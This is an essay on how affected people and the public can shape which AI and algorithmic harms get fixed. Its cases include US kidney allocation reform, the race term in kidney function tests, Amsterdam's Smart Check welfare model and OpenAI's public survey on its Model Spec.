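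Suppose 500 people send in 1,200 comments. An information specialist drops those outside the scope, groups those about the same issue and rewrites each group as one clear question. The comment "It told my sister to wait" might contribute to the question "How often does a chatbot's advice delay urgent care?" The specialist then looks for reliable research on each question and removes those already answered, leaving perhaps 60.

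A second survey asks people to pick the ten that matter most to them. Partnerships usually look at patients' and clinicians' votes separately before combining them, which can change the result. The table shows a hypothetical vote by 400 patients and 100 clinicians.

| Question | Patients who chose it | Clinicians who chose it | All votes pooled | Equal weight for each group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
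| Is the advice as safe in Somali as in English? | 25% | 80% | 36% | 52.5% |
| Does the chatbot put people off seeing a doctor? | 50% | 10% | 42% | 30% |

Pooling patients' and clinicians' votes puts the question about seeing a doctor first because patients outnumber clinicians four to one. Weighting the two groups equally reverses the order. But other patients could still outvote Somali-speaking patients, as on the clinic's panel.

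About 25 questions go to a final workshop, usually a single day with up to 30 people. Participants rank the questions alone beforehand, so that the most confident speakers don't sway everyone else. They then split into small groups that mix patients, carers and clinicians. Each person explains which questions they ranked highest and lowest, and the group arranges a set of cards in an agreed order. Organisers add up the groups' rankings, reshuffle the groups and repeat the exercise. Finally, all the participants agree on the top ten.

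Adding up ranks favours questions that nobody strongly opposes. If three groups rank a question 1st, 3rd and 14th, its total is 18, so it loses to a question that all three rank 5th, which totals 15. A harm that matters enormously to a few people could therefore lose, though the final discussion gives them a chance to argue for it.

The procedure takes control of the agenda away from researchers and companies, who usually set it. But funders still control the money, and they can adopt the top ten or ignore it.

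To rank AI harms, organisers would also have to change the step that removes answered questions so that it removes only problems somebody has fixed. Otherwise, if the vendor's own tests had already shown that the Somali advice was dangerous, the specialist would remove that question even though nobody had fixed the chatbot.

### A decade of argument over kidneys

About 100,000 people in the United States are waiting for a kidney. When a donor dies without having named a recipient, a national formula helps decide who gets the organ. The formula is a set of scoring rules and does not learn from data, but like many AI systems it favours some people over others. In his book *Voices in the Code*, published by the Russell Sage Foundation, the scholar David Robinson describes how the formula changed. He summarised the story in a panel discussion, which Hendrix (2023) transcribed under the same title.

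The old rules for allocating donated kidneys could give a young donor's kidney to an old patient who would die long before it wore out, and an old donor's kidney to a young patient who would soon need another (Stanford HAI, *Evolution of an Algorithm*, 2020). In 2003 the national transplant network ordered a review. Its kidney committee spent three years modelling 30 sets of rules (Formica, Friedewald and Aeder, *Changing the Kidney Allocation System*, 2016). This work produced a measure called life years from transplant, which the network defines as how long a patient could expect to survive with a specific kidney compared with staying on dialysis (OPTN, 2008).

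In February 2007, hundreds of surgeons, nurses, data scientists, transplant recipients and living donors met at a hotel by Dallas airport to discuss a plan to change how donated kidneys were allocated. A graph by an independent group of analysts showed that people in their 20s would go from receiving 7% of kidneys to 23%, while the share for people in their 50s would fall by about half. Clive Grawe, a 54-year-old traffic engineer with an inherited kidney disease, ran marathons and had looked after his health for decades. Speaking at lunch, he argued that the plan would punish him for not having needed a kidney sooner. Many other patients and advocates also called it unfair. The plan would also have favoured people who were healthier to begin with, who tended to be richer and white.

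| Proposal | Main rule | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Life years from transplant | Favour the patients who would gain the most years of life | The committee dropped it after objections from patients and others |
| Age matching | Match the best 20% of kidneys to patients expected to live longest, and the rest to patients within 15 years of the donor's age | The government argued that it broke the Age Discrimination Act |
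| Final system, December 2014 | Match the best 20% of kidneys to the 20% of adults expected to live longest, and rely mainly on waiting time for the rest | It took effect |

The final system also changed how the formula counts waiting time. It used to start when a doctor put a patient on the list, which favored those who saw a specialist early. Now it starts when a patient begins dialysis, even if they join the list later. This particularly helped Black Americans, who have kidney failure at three to four times the rate of white Americans and often joined the list later. Two years after the change, UNOS, the non-profit that runs the system, reported that Black and Hispanic patients were receiving transplants in line with their share of the waiting list. That comparison leaves out people who never reach the list. OpenNotes' *JAMA Viewpoint Calls for Greater Transparency in Organ Transplant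 Selection Committees* (2025) describes how hospitals still exclude patients and families from decisions about who is eligible.

Robinson compares what the experts wanted before outsiders got involved with what they ended up with, and the two differ a great deal. Many experts are still angry that the system doesn't maximise life years. This is fairly strong evidence that public input influenced the outcome, although the law also ruled out one of the alternatives. Weimer and Wilk (2016) think the process shows that rule-making with stakeholders can combine evidence and values. Robinson had expected to find organisers collecting opinions that people already held, but found participants changing one another's minds about what was fair. The chief executive of UNOS was dismissive of public participation, comparing it to putting a toddler's drawing on the wall in an email that became public.

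Simulations suggested that the new rules would raise the median life of a transplanted kidney only from 8.82 to 9.07 years. Under the compromise, a younger patient might have got more years of use from any kidney that went to an older one. *Burden of excess mortality after implementation of the new kidney allocation system* raises the possibility that middle-aged recipients bore a disproportionate share of extra deaths after the change.

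The delay also hurt patients. The network's 2008 document proposed counting time on dialysis, but the change didn't come until the end of 2014. Taking part was also expensive and time-consuming for people who had to fly to a hotel and give up a day. Grawe heard about the Dallas meeting through a patient group, and another activist heard from his kidney doctor, who sat on the policy committee. Robinson calls the outreach haphazard and doesn't recommend it as a model.

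In ten years of participation, the debate also barely addressed geography because the people in charge had not raised it. Yet Stanford HAI reports that waiting times were up to 20 times longer in some territories than in others. In 2017 Miriam Holman, a New York patient who urgently needed a lung, sued over the boundaries, and the authorities began to change the lung rules within days. In 2021 the network replaced the old territories for kidneys with a radius of 250 nautical miles, according to *Care of Adults with Advanced Chronic Kidney Disease*.

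### What health AI projects let people change

Health AI projects that report participation usually give participants much less control. Rambach and colleagues screened 4,318 records and found 37 studies in which clinical staff helped develop or test AI tools for clinical decisions. Doctors took part in nearly all the studies and nurses in many. Staff described what they needed, tried out prototypes and asked for clearer explanations of the AI's advice. Developers mostly kept control of the model itself, though in six studies staff helped identify the variables it should learn from.

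The review looked for studies that involved clinical staff, so it can't show how often developers involve patients, though a few of the 37 studies also included patients or carers. Most studies reported no explicit discussion of fairness, bias or discrimination with participants. In four, participants raised related concerns more directly, such as a model working less well for some groups of patients. Rambach and colleagues caution that participants may have discussed topics that the papers don't mention.

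Who takes part can affect what a model learns. Nurses notice small changes in a patient's behaviour that hospital records often don't capture in a usable form. A model trained on those records will miss these changes, and a panel of doctors may not realise that anything is missing. One project ran separate sessions for doctors and nurses to reduce the effect of rank, which other projects could easily copy.

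Dantas and colleagues reviewed 40 studies of how patients, carers and the public were involved in developing digital tools for cancer care. Of these, 32 covered early design and 10 covered putting a tool into use, with some covering both. None involved people in governing or monitoring a tool after its release. Only two studies engaged with AI or data-driven methods, and most of the rest concerned apps, websites and remote appointments, so the review is weak evidence about AI. But if patients rarely help oversee ordinary apps, they probably don't often help oversee machine-learning models either.

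Community involvement seems even rarer. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* (Bielick, Awwad and colleagues, 2026) cites a review that searched 10,880 publications and found 21 studies reporting any community involvement, only one of which involved communities during model design. None of these reviews gives a true rate of participation, because database searches also return many irrelevant papers.

In Peel, a region of Ontario with high rates of type 2 diabetes, a team had built two models that predict who will develop the disease or its complications. *Principles and Practices of Community Engagement in AI for Population Health* (Abejirinde, Itanyi and colleagues, 2025) describes a 90-minute workshop on how to involve the community in using them. Of the 30 participants, six were patients or carers, while 12 belonged to the project team and three to its funder. The organisers used a version of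 the nominal group technique, in which people write down ideas silently before they discuss and rank them.

The team had drawn ten principles from earlier papers, and 23 people ranked them. Trust came first, followed by equity, accountability, transparency, codesign and value alignment. Power-sharing and empowerment were not in the top six. Patients cast at most six of the 23 votes, and the team published a single combined ranking, so the results don't show that patients don't want power. A James Lind partnership would have looked at patients' votes separately. Participants also said that accountability should include leading decisions jointly with the community. But patients had no part in defining the problem or building the models, as Abejirinde and colleagues acknowledge, so the biggest decisions had been made before the workshop started. The team planned to set up a community advisory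 group for the later stages.

In Tower Hamlets, a poor borough of London, Remfry, Reynolds and colleagues involved people earlier. For *Using Arts‐Based Methods to Involve People Living in Tower Hamlets* (2026), they worked with a local health charity to invite 22 people who had several long-term conditions and no experience of advising researchers. Six of them spoke no English. Nobody dropped out of the six two-hour workshops, where, with an interpreter present, participants marked on body outlines where they felt ill, made collages about their medicines, worked with clay and tried an AI image generator.

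The participants produced more than 20 questions and topics for a project that applies AI to health records. They asked about poor housing, what happens to people who can't get a doctor's appointment, and whether AI could predict periods of good health as well as illness. Predicting good health would change the model's purpose, and people testing a finished screen would be unlikely to suggest it. The image generator mostly drew white people unless participants asked for something else, which surprised those who had thought of AI as knowledgeable and accurate.

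However, the funding call had already fixed the overall topic, and the project's data did not cover local pharmacies, which participants considered important. Remfry and colleagues plan to use some of the priorities and to check models' performance across ethnic groups. In their 2026 paper, nearly three years after the workshops, they still described much of the participants' influence as yet to come.

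### What carries over to a chatbot

These projects had advantages that the developer of a general-purpose chatbot lacks. People with an inherited kidney disease have a diagnosis, a patient association and often a doctor who has known them for years. Ethics boards review much health research before it starts. Each tool also has a specific purpose. A chatbot has users all over the world, most of whom have nothing else in common, and they use it for things its developer never planned. A steering group would struggle to set the scope of a partnership on "chatbot harms", because survey responses would range from cheating at school to suicide.

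Bielick and colleagues argue that developers and hospitals should evaluate health AI for a specific task in a specific place, and they suggest community boards with a veto over model updates. The clinic with Somali-speaking patients could set up such a board now, but it can't retrain the model, and a veto is useful only if the vendor keeps the old version running. The approach also depends on local funding. Bielick and colleagues cite a study in which 61% of US hospitals using predictive models checked the models' accuracy locally and 44% checked for bias, with lower rates at hospitals serving the most vulnerable people.

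The kidney debate suggests that a large and divided public is not the main obstacle. The debate covered a whole country, and its participants had directly opposed interests. It worked as well as it did because one body had the authority to change the formula and independent analysts showed what each change would do. Chatbot developers could provide similar analysis. For example, before tightening its rules on medical questions, a company could publish how often the new version refuses to answer in each language. If refusals rose from 5% to 8% in English but from 5% to 30% in Somali, parents could argue about those figures as Grawe argued about the graph in Dallas.

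Robinson points out that an organisation can afford more careful deliberation if it spreads the expense over more decisions. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users involves far more decisions than a transplant system, so cost is a weaker objection to such deliberation than it looks.

The speed of AI development is a harder problem. A company that releases a new model every few months can't spend ten years debating each one, and a workshop about this year's interface may be useless next year. Priorities last longer, so a James Lind partnership on health advice could guide testing for years with questions that apply to every new version, such as "Is the advice as safe in my language?" Scandinavian participatory design probably transfers best to employers that bring AI into the workplace, because staff may have a union to bargain for them, while most people who use a chatbot at home can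 only stop using it.

Developers should also be careful about applying the results of participation in one field to another. In *Shaping the Future of AI in Organ Transplantation*, Kourounis, Gilbert and colleagues (2026) want transplant recipients and the public to take part at every stage. They cite studies in which British recipients accepted AI but were wary of leaving it unsupervised in high-stakes tasks. Those views don't show what people want from a homework chatbot. The wider public can also be harsher than the people affected. Robinson mentions surveys in which people wanted former alcoholics to have lower priority for liver transplants than other patients, even if the former alcoholics would do better.

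Deborah Raji, a researcher on the panel in Hendrix's transcript, suggested that developers don't need to gather every view before release, and that people should also be able to challenge a system afterwards. Patients can describe how a system affects them, as they did with the race term in kidney function tests, even if they can't say which variables it should use. Challenges after release suit a product with no fixed purpose, because users can report harms that nobody foresaw. For this to work, people have to know that an AI system affected them, and someone with the power to change the system has to answer their complaints.

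## Who decides which harms get fixed?

An organisation that accepts several complaints rarely repairs everything at once, so somebody has to rank the harms. The ranking usually depends on how serious each harm is, how many people it affects, what a repair would cost, and how likely the harm is to lead to a lawsuit or a fine. The organisation responsible for the harm normally supplies all of these figures.

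### Ranking harms by numbers

The simplest score multiplies the number of people affected by the severity of the harm to each. Suppose the vendor of the clinic's chatbot finds two harms. Harm A is a booking error that wastes a few minutes for each of 100,000 patients, and the vendor gives it a severity of 1. Harm B is unsafe fever advice to 200 families, and the vendor gives it a severity of 400.

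A: 100,000 × 1 = 100,000

B: 200 × 400 = 80,000

The vendor therefore repairs the booking system first. With a severity of 600, harm B would score 120,000 and come first. The order changes at 500, and no measurement can show whether dangerous advice about a baby is 400 or 600 times as bad as having to rebook. A product manager and a parent would probably choose very different numbers, and the vendor will use the product manager's. Even people who regularly rate harms disagree. *AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which curators of the AI Incident Database gave the same incident different severity ratings.

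The number of people affected can be just as uncertain. If 300 families are affected and the vendor knows about only 200, harm B scores 120,000 even at the lower severity.

Repair costs can reverse the order again. If repairing the booking system costs €500,000 and repairing the fever advice costs €100,000, a euro spent on the advice removes four times as much harm, even at a severity of 400. Ranking by legal exposure might put the booking system first instead. If clinics have a 20% chance of winning €2 million from the vendor over lost bookings, the expected cost is €400,000. If each of the 200 families has a 1% chance of winning €50,000, their claims add only €100,000. Parents who don't know that the English advice was safer are unlikely to sue, so harms that victims can't see count for little under this method. Companies' disclosures to investors have a similar gap. Vei and colleagues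 describe a published score that weighs business value against possible fines, and they complain that most risk frameworks assess harm from the company's point of view.

Multiplication also lets enough small annoyances outweigh a death. An organisation can prevent that by repairing every life-threatening fault first, however few people it affects. Somebody still has to decide which faults are life-threatening, but that is much easier than choosing between 400 and 600.

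### Ranking harms with only an order

Vei and colleagues propose a method that needs only an order of severity. They tried it on 816 annotations of incidents from the AIAAIC repository, in which experts had recorded the type of harm and the group harmed. First they put nine groups in order, from the one whose harms they treated as least severe to the one whose harms they treated as most severe. For each type of harm, they then calculated what share of the annotations fell on each group and turned the shares into a score from 0 to 1. The score is the area under a curve, but it comes to the same thing as:

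score = (average rank of the groups harmed − 0.5) ÷ number of groups

If 60% of a harm falls on the lowest of three groups, 30% on the middle and 10% on the highest, the harm has an average rank of 1.5 and a score of 0.33. Reversing the shares raises the score to 0.67.

In the trial, political and economic harms scored highest, at 0.85. Physical harms scored 0.73 and financial harms 0.51. Swapping up to five pairs of neighbouring groups barely changed the ranking, but completely reordering the groups could put the score for physical harms anywhere from 0.13 to 0.86. Small disagreements about severity therefore have little effect on the results, but a basic dispute about whose harms matter most could change them substantially.

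The formula also brings numbers back in by averaging the ranks. This treats every step between neighbouring groups as equal, which the people who supplied the order never agreed to. The trial ranked victims rather than the severity of their injuries. It placed the general public at the top and workers in the middle, so among physical harms a bruise to a passer-by would count for more than a worker's death. Vei and colleagues call their order illustrative and let users replace it, including with one that affected people have chosen.

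Ranking harms by severity isn't enough to settle the vendor's problem. It shows that the fever advice is worse for each person affected, but not whether 200 serious harms outweigh 100,000 trivial ones.

### What happened after 1,060 incidents

Xiao and colleagues examined what followed 1,060 incidents that AIAAIC recorded before December 2024. They developed ten categories of response from 200 incidents, then used GPT-4 Turbo to label the full set. On a sample, the model matched human coders 87% of the time on the type of response and 79% on who responded, so the smaller percentages in the table are rough.

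| Response | Share of incidents | Who acted most often |
|---|---|---|
| Public outcry | 9.0% | General public (70 of 95) |
| Statement by those responsible | 51.0% | AI companies (489 of 541) |
| Investigation | 33.7% | Regulators and governments (220 of 357) |
| Start of legal action | 16.6% | Affected users (84 of 176) |
| Fine, ban, prosecution or dismissal | 10.8% | Regulators and governments (101 of 114) |
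| Compensation | 6.1% | AI companies (53 of 65) |
| Removal of content or recall | 11.4% | AI companies (97 of 121) |
| Change to the system's design | 10.6% | AI companies (109 of 112) |
| End of a product or feature | 4.4% | AI companies (39 of 47) |
| New law or policy | 7.5% | Regulators and governments (54 of 79) |

Xiao and colleagues class penalties, compensation and removals as remedy, which occurred in 25% of incidents. They class design changes, discontinued products and new rules as reform, which occurred in 20%. An earlier version of the study gave 15% for remedy and 28% for reform, probably because it counted removals as reform.

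Half of the incidents led to a statement, but these statements include denials. After one crash, Tesla published vehicle logs to suggest that the driver was at fault. Penalties don't necessarily help victims either, because fines generally go to the state. Facebook paid a $5 billion fine over the Cambridge Analytica scandal, while a Milan court ordered Google to pay €3,800 to an entrepreneur whose reputation had been damaged by its autocomplete suggestions.

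Affected people appear almost entirely in the rows for outcry and legal action. Users helped arrange compensation in about one incident, and the researchers found no case in which affected people helped carry out a recall, a redesign, a shutdown or a change of policy. Almost no incident showed evidence that anyone had consulted them. The news reports behind AIAAIC's records seldom mention consultation and can miss private settlements, so the true figures are probably higher, but it would take a great deal of unreported consultation to change the overall pattern.

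The courts matter more to victims than Xiao and colleagues suggest when they write that regulators and advocacy groups started legal action more often than the people directly affected. In their own counts, affected users took legal action in 84 incidents and affected non-users in 27, compared with 44 for advocacy groups and 23 for regulators. However, few cases ended during the study, and those brought by regulators were far more likely to have consequences.

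### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam's city government went much further than most organisations in looking for harm before it occurred. In 2019 it began designing Smart Check, a model to pick out welfare applications that needed investigation. Investigators can demand bank records and visit homes unannounced, and more than half of their investigations of applications found no wrongdoing. The city wanted fewer investigations and a higher share that found errors. It expected to save €2.4 million a year and to keep up to 125 people out of debt collection. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a story by reporters from three news organisations, describes the project.

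The model calculated a risk score from 15 pieces of information, such as an applicant's assets and previous benefits. It learned from 3,400 past investigations, so it could learn the investigators' prejudices. In late 2021, city staff presented the plan to the Participation Council, a committee of up to 15 benefit recipients and advocates that advised the city. In March 2022 the council told the city to stop. According to the city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, the council considered the use of age as a risk factor discriminatory. It also objected to processing so much personal data without democratic control to catch a small number of irregular applications. The council put fraud at about 3% of applications.

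The city removed age and some other variables but kept going. That May, its first test showed bias against migrants and men. The figures in Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* show that the amount of bias depended on how bias was defined.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
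| Share of the whole group wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share flagged among people with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model treats non-Dutch applicants worse on the first three measures and better on the fourth. No realistic model can equalise all four when groups differ in how many applications need investigating. City officials chose to equalise the second measure because a wrongful investigation harms the person investigated.

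They did so by reweighting the past cases the model learned from. Among applications that had needed investigation, the developers gave more weight to applicants with a Western nationality and less to those with a non-Western one. Among applications that had not needed it, they did the opposite. The two nationality groups then had almost the same share of wrongful flags. The developers corrected only for nationality, and the gap between parents and non-parents grew.

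The city tried the model on nearly 1,600 real applications in 2023. This time it wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than others. Lighthouse Reports found that the model mostly increased the number of investigations and was barely better than caseworkers at finding problems. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the model seemed to perform better than the old method, and the bias analysis was inconclusive. Neither account is easy to check, because the model replaced the caseworkers' first screening during the pilot and the city had no parallel decisions to compare it with.

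It may be fair to call the bias results "inconclusive." If half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men, a rate 22% higher for women would mean it wrongly flagged about 98 women and 80 men. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in six. But the city had promised to prevent discrimination, and an inconclusive result could not show that it had kept that promise.

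Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023, and the elected city council agreed the following April. The project had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte. Its manager had wanted another 12 months of testing.

openresearch.amsterdam calls citizen participation crucial, which is true of the variables the city removed but doubtful as an explanation for the shutdown. The Participation Council had asked the city to stop 20 months earlier. An outside adviser, Hans de Zwart, also recommended ending the project in November 2023, but Groot Wassink's stated reason was that the city couldn't rule out discrimination. If the pilot had shown no bias, the city would probably have continued, although most of the Participation Council's objections would still have applied.

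### The race term in kidney tests

In the United States, campaigners against a biased health calculation had more success. Laboratories use a person's age, sex and blood level of creatinine, a waste product, to estimate how well their kidneys filter blood. The equation that researchers published in 2009 also multiplied the result by 1.159 if the patient was Black. In earlier studies, Black participants had, on average, more creatinine in their blood than others with the same kidney function, and researchers attributed this to greater muscle mass on weak evidence.

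The multiplier made Black patients' kidneys look healthier. A patient can start building up waiting time for a transplant when the estimate falls to 20 or below. A Black patient whose estimate was 18 before the multiplier would get a result of 20.9 and have to wait, while a white patient with the same blood test result could join the list and start building up time.

Medical students at several universities campaigned against the race term, as did some doctors and patients. A few hospitals dropped it on their own, starting with Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston in 2017. In 2020 the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology set up a joint task force that included patients. Its members heard from experts and the public, considered 26 ways of estimating kidney function and narrowed them to five. They compared these on accuracy, the diversity of the people studied, the consequences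 for patients and how easily laboratories could adopt them. In September 2021 they recommended that all US laboratories immediately adopt a new equation without race. They also wanted wider use of cystatin C, a blood marker that depends less on muscle.

The task force would have produced larger errors by simply deleting the multiplier. *New Creatinine- and Cystatin C–Based Equations to Estimate GFR without Race* (Inker, Eneanya and colleagues, 2021) compared the estimates with direct measurements of kidney function.

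| Equation | Typical error for Black patients | Typical error for others |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 equation with the race term | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high |
| 2009 equation with the term deleted | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high |
| New equation without race | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high |

The old equation overestimated Black patients' kidney function, and the new one underestimates it by about as much. The new equation is also less accurate for everyone else. Critics objected that lower estimates could lead doctors to diagnose disease in healthy Black people, reduce their doses of some medicines or turn them away as kidney donors. For other patients, overestimates could delay a diagnosis. Supporters replied that race is a social category and a poor guide to anyone's muscle mass, and that the old errors had kept Black patients from specialists and transplants.

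The national transplant network, which had also changed the kidney allocation rules, banned race-based estimates in 2022. From January 2023 it required hospitals to find Black patients on the waiting list whom the old equation had delayed, and to credit them with the lost time. The Associated Press reported in April 2024 that more than 14,300 people had gained an average of two years, and that more than 2,800 of them had received a transplant.

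Correcting the waiting times remedied past harm, which is much rarer than promising to do better. It was possible because hospitals had kept old test results and one body controlled the list. The correction came too late for patients who had died, and it created no extra kidneys, so people who weren't credited with extra waiting time moved down the list. They had no right to places they held because of someone else's faulty test, but some will still wait longer.

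### Fixes that harm someone else

The kidney task force knew that its equation would shift errors from one group to another and published the figures. Developers often discover such effects only later. The best-known example is early filters for toxic language, which were meant to protect minorities from abuse. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) found that models trained on common datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English offensive as other tweets. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) examined a large collection of web text used to train language models and found that a list of banned words had removed 42% of the documents most likely to be in African American English but only 6% of those in white-aligned English.

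Later training methods rely less on lists of words, but some of the harm has become harder to see. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) found that language models given text in African American English matched its speakers with less prestigious jobs, even though the prompts didn't mention race. Training on human feedback had made the models more positive about Black people when a prompt named them, so a test that looked only for openly racist statements would have recorded an improvement. But the training had not removed the prejudice against the dialect.

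Newer work on reweighting, the method Amsterdam used, shows how a fairness score can improve because one group is worse off. Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, simulated 3,000 datasets for each of several conditions. In one, a minority made up 20% of the population and 13.5% of its members had a medical condition, compared with 10% of everyone else. Standard reweighting gives each case this weight:

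weight = share expected if group and illness were unrelated ÷ share observed

Overall, 10.7% of people are ill, so an ill member of the minority gets a weight of 0.107 ÷ 0.135 = 0.79, while an ill member of the majority gets 0.107 ÷ 0.10 = 1.07. The model therefore learns less from the minority's illnesses and predicts fewer of them. The minority's rate of missed cases rose by 6 percentage points, or about 82 more missed patients per 10,000 members. Roughly three-quarters of the reduction in the gap between the groups came from missing more cases in the minority. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so a developer who checked only accuracy and the gap would think the fix had worked.

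These simulations assume that the medical records are correct. If doctors had failed to diagnose the minority's illnesses, reweighting could move the model's predictions closer to the truth. The effect also depends on what a prediction is used for. Amsterdam's developers wanted to lower non-Western applicants' risk scores because a high score could lead to an investigation. In a hospital, a high score can lead to treatment, so lowering it could leave a patient untreated.

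A developer can catch many of these problems by reporting the number of errors in each group before and after a fix, including groups the fix was not meant to help. The harm to parents in Amsterdam came to light because Lighthouse Reports looked at whether applicants had children, which the city's own bias analysis had not done.

### Repairing a system or refusing it

The kidney campaigners wanted a better test, and nobody proposed that doctors stop testing kidneys. Similarly, the city could answer the Participation Council's complaint about age by removing a variable. But debiasing could not have answered the Council's complaint about proportionality, because if 3% of applications are fraudulent, even a perfectly accurate model has to process the personal data of the other 97%.

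Organisers can tell the two kinds of dispute apart by asking objectors what test result would change their minds. Someone who names an error rate wants the system repaired. If they say no result would be good enough, they object to the system's existence, and developers can't settle the dispute by offering a better version. *Automatically disadvantaged?*, from the Max Planck Society, describes a study in which a hypothetical right of appeal only slightly increased benefit recipients' trust in AI decisions and did not change their basic rejection of them.

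Courts can settle such disputes when a legal right is at stake. In 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that SyRI, a Dutch government system for identifying possible welfare fraud, violated the right to private life (*Applied and Filtered*, 2026). Equalizing the system's error rates across groups would not have fixed that violation.

The best argument against withdrawing a system is that people may go back to something just as bad. Amsterdam's analysis had found that caseworkers wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often than others. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, points out that stopping the pilot was also a decision to return to the caseworkers' process. The city promised a report on caseworkers' biases but has postponed it several times. Anke van der Vliet, a member of the Participation Council, replied that the council had always called the old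 process discriminatory. She and other advocates wanted the city to deal with low benefits, constant paperwork and officials' distrust of claimants. De Zwart asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied.

Withdrawal may also be temporary. Xiao and colleagues found 47 incidents in which someone, usually the company itself, withdrew a product or feature. These companies had no duty to explain the decision or keep it in force, and similar features sometimes came back.

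Amsterdam would have risked less work if it had decided whether to have Smart Check before building it. The elected city council learned of the project only in March 2023, the month officials had planned to start the pilot. Councillor Elisabeth IJmker said the council was being informed, not asked to vote. By then the city had spent years on technical questions, and stopping meant discarding that work.

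The city abolished the Participation Council in January 2024 after an evaluation found that the arrangement wasn't working properly, according to Gemeente Amsterdam (2024), which does not mention Smart Check. Under Gemeente Amsterdam's *Verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (2025), the city executive appoints the six to twelve members of a new advisory council, and former Participation Council members can't join. The new council can advise on any plan for carrying out the welfare laws, normally within six weeks of a request. The executive must consider advice that arrives on time, but it can still go ahead with a system the council wants to stop.

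## Does public input change how chatbots behave?

Amsterdam's Participation Council could object to one system with one purpose. Someone who wants to influence a chatbot such as ChatGPT is dealing with a product that answers questions on almost anything and that its company adjusts every few weeks. Anthropic and OpenAI have each asked roughly 1,000 people how their models should behave, and both got usable answers, but it is much harder to show that those answers changed the behavior of the chatbots people actually use.

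### Where a chatbot's behaviour is set

A chatbot's default behaviour is what it does unless told otherwise. OpenAI describes the defaults it wants in the Model Spec, a public document containing rules and sample answers. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that any employee can propose a change and that staff from several departments approve the final text. The company then trains its models to follow the document, but the results are imperfect because a model may lag behind a new rule or learn something that conflicts with it. Other parts of the product, such as monitoring and memory, also affect what users see.

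Some rules are much harder to change than others. The October 2025 version of the Spec (OpenAI, 2025) ranks instructions on five levels. Nobody can override a "root" rule in a conversation, and only OpenAI can override a "system" rule. The next three levels are instructions from developers who build on the model, instructions from users, and guidelines that the model can drop if the context suggests it. A user can therefore get ChatGPT to insult them for fun but can't get it to explain how to build a bomb.

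Outsiders can comment on the Spec, take part in a survey about it, rate answers for use in training, or complain about the finished product. In each case, the company decides what to do with their input.

### OpenAI's survey, step by step

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (August 2025) describes the company's most detailed attempt to put public input into the Spec. OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Participants had to be able to read English but could explain their choices in their own language.

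Participants judged sample responses rather than the Spec itself. Each saw 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where people might reasonably want different answers, such as whether a universal basic income would help the US economy. Every prompt came with four responses, one from GPT-4o and three that a model had written to reflect different opinions about the best answer. Participants ranked the four, gave their reasons, rated some ready-made criteria for a good answer and could add their own.

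OpenAI then had GPT-5 Thinking rank the same responses by applying the Spec. On average, people agreed with this ranking about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The company used two methods to look for rule changes that would close these gaps. In the automated method, a reasoning model studied the disagreements, proposed new wording and kept whatever brought the Spec-based ranking closer to the participants' rankings. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a reasoning model judged whether participants' written explanations supported those changes. The researcher noticed things the automated process missed, inferring from one conversation that participants would want a chatbot to respond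 to indirect signs of suicidal intent.

| Step | Who carried it out |
|---|---|
| Choosing the prompts and responses | OpenAI, using AI models |
| Ranking the responses by preference | Participants |
| Ranking them by the Spec | GPT-5 Thinking |
| Drafting changes to the Spec | A researcher or a reasoning model |
| Checking the drafts against participants' views | AI models |
| Adopting, deferring or rejecting the drafts | OpenAI's internal review |

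On Arnstein's ladder, this is consultation.

### What OpenAI adopted

The clearest change concerns political content. *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a summary of the exercise by the software vendor OwnYourAI, gives the old and new wording. The old rule allowed "general persuasive political content" that did not exploit the characteristics of a person or group. The new one allows political content for a broad audience on any topic, including a particular politician, party or campaign. A model following it should write a speech in favour of a named candidate if asked. The old wording arguably allowed that too, so OpenAI counted the change as a clarification.

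Public input probably affected other passages as well. In its *Model Release Notes* for 12 September 2025, OpenAI credits the exercise with "several other improvements" to the Spec but doesn't list them. Under the October version, models should respond to indirect expressions of suicidal intent, and one example shows a model criticising conversion therapy as unscientific. Both fit what participants wanted, but OpenAI was also rewriting its mental health guidance that autumn for other reasons, so the match doesn't show that the survey led to either passage.

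Many participants wanted the chatbot to produce political content tailored to particular people, and many wanted it to write erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI turned down both. It rejected tailored political content because of the risk of political targeting on a huge scale. It said it agreed with allowing erotica in principle but needed more research and better safeguards first. OpenAI had been considering a "grown-up mode" since users asked for one in 2024, so the public was mostly backing an idea the company already had.

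Both refusals concern rules near the top of the hierarchy. The ban on targeted political manipulation is a root rule, and the ban on erotica is a system rule. OpenAI says in its account of the exercise that it is less likely to adopt changes to higher-ranking rules. The political clarification it adopted also applied to a root rule, but it changed the rule's wording and not its principle. Participants could therefore influence the wording of OpenAI's strictest rules much more easily than what those rules forbid.

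### What 80% agreement means

The 80% figure is weaker evidence of approval of the Spec than it sounds. Four responses form six pairs. If OpenAI counted agreement by pairs, a random ranking would match a participant's on three of the six on average, or 50%, and 80% means matching on nearly five.

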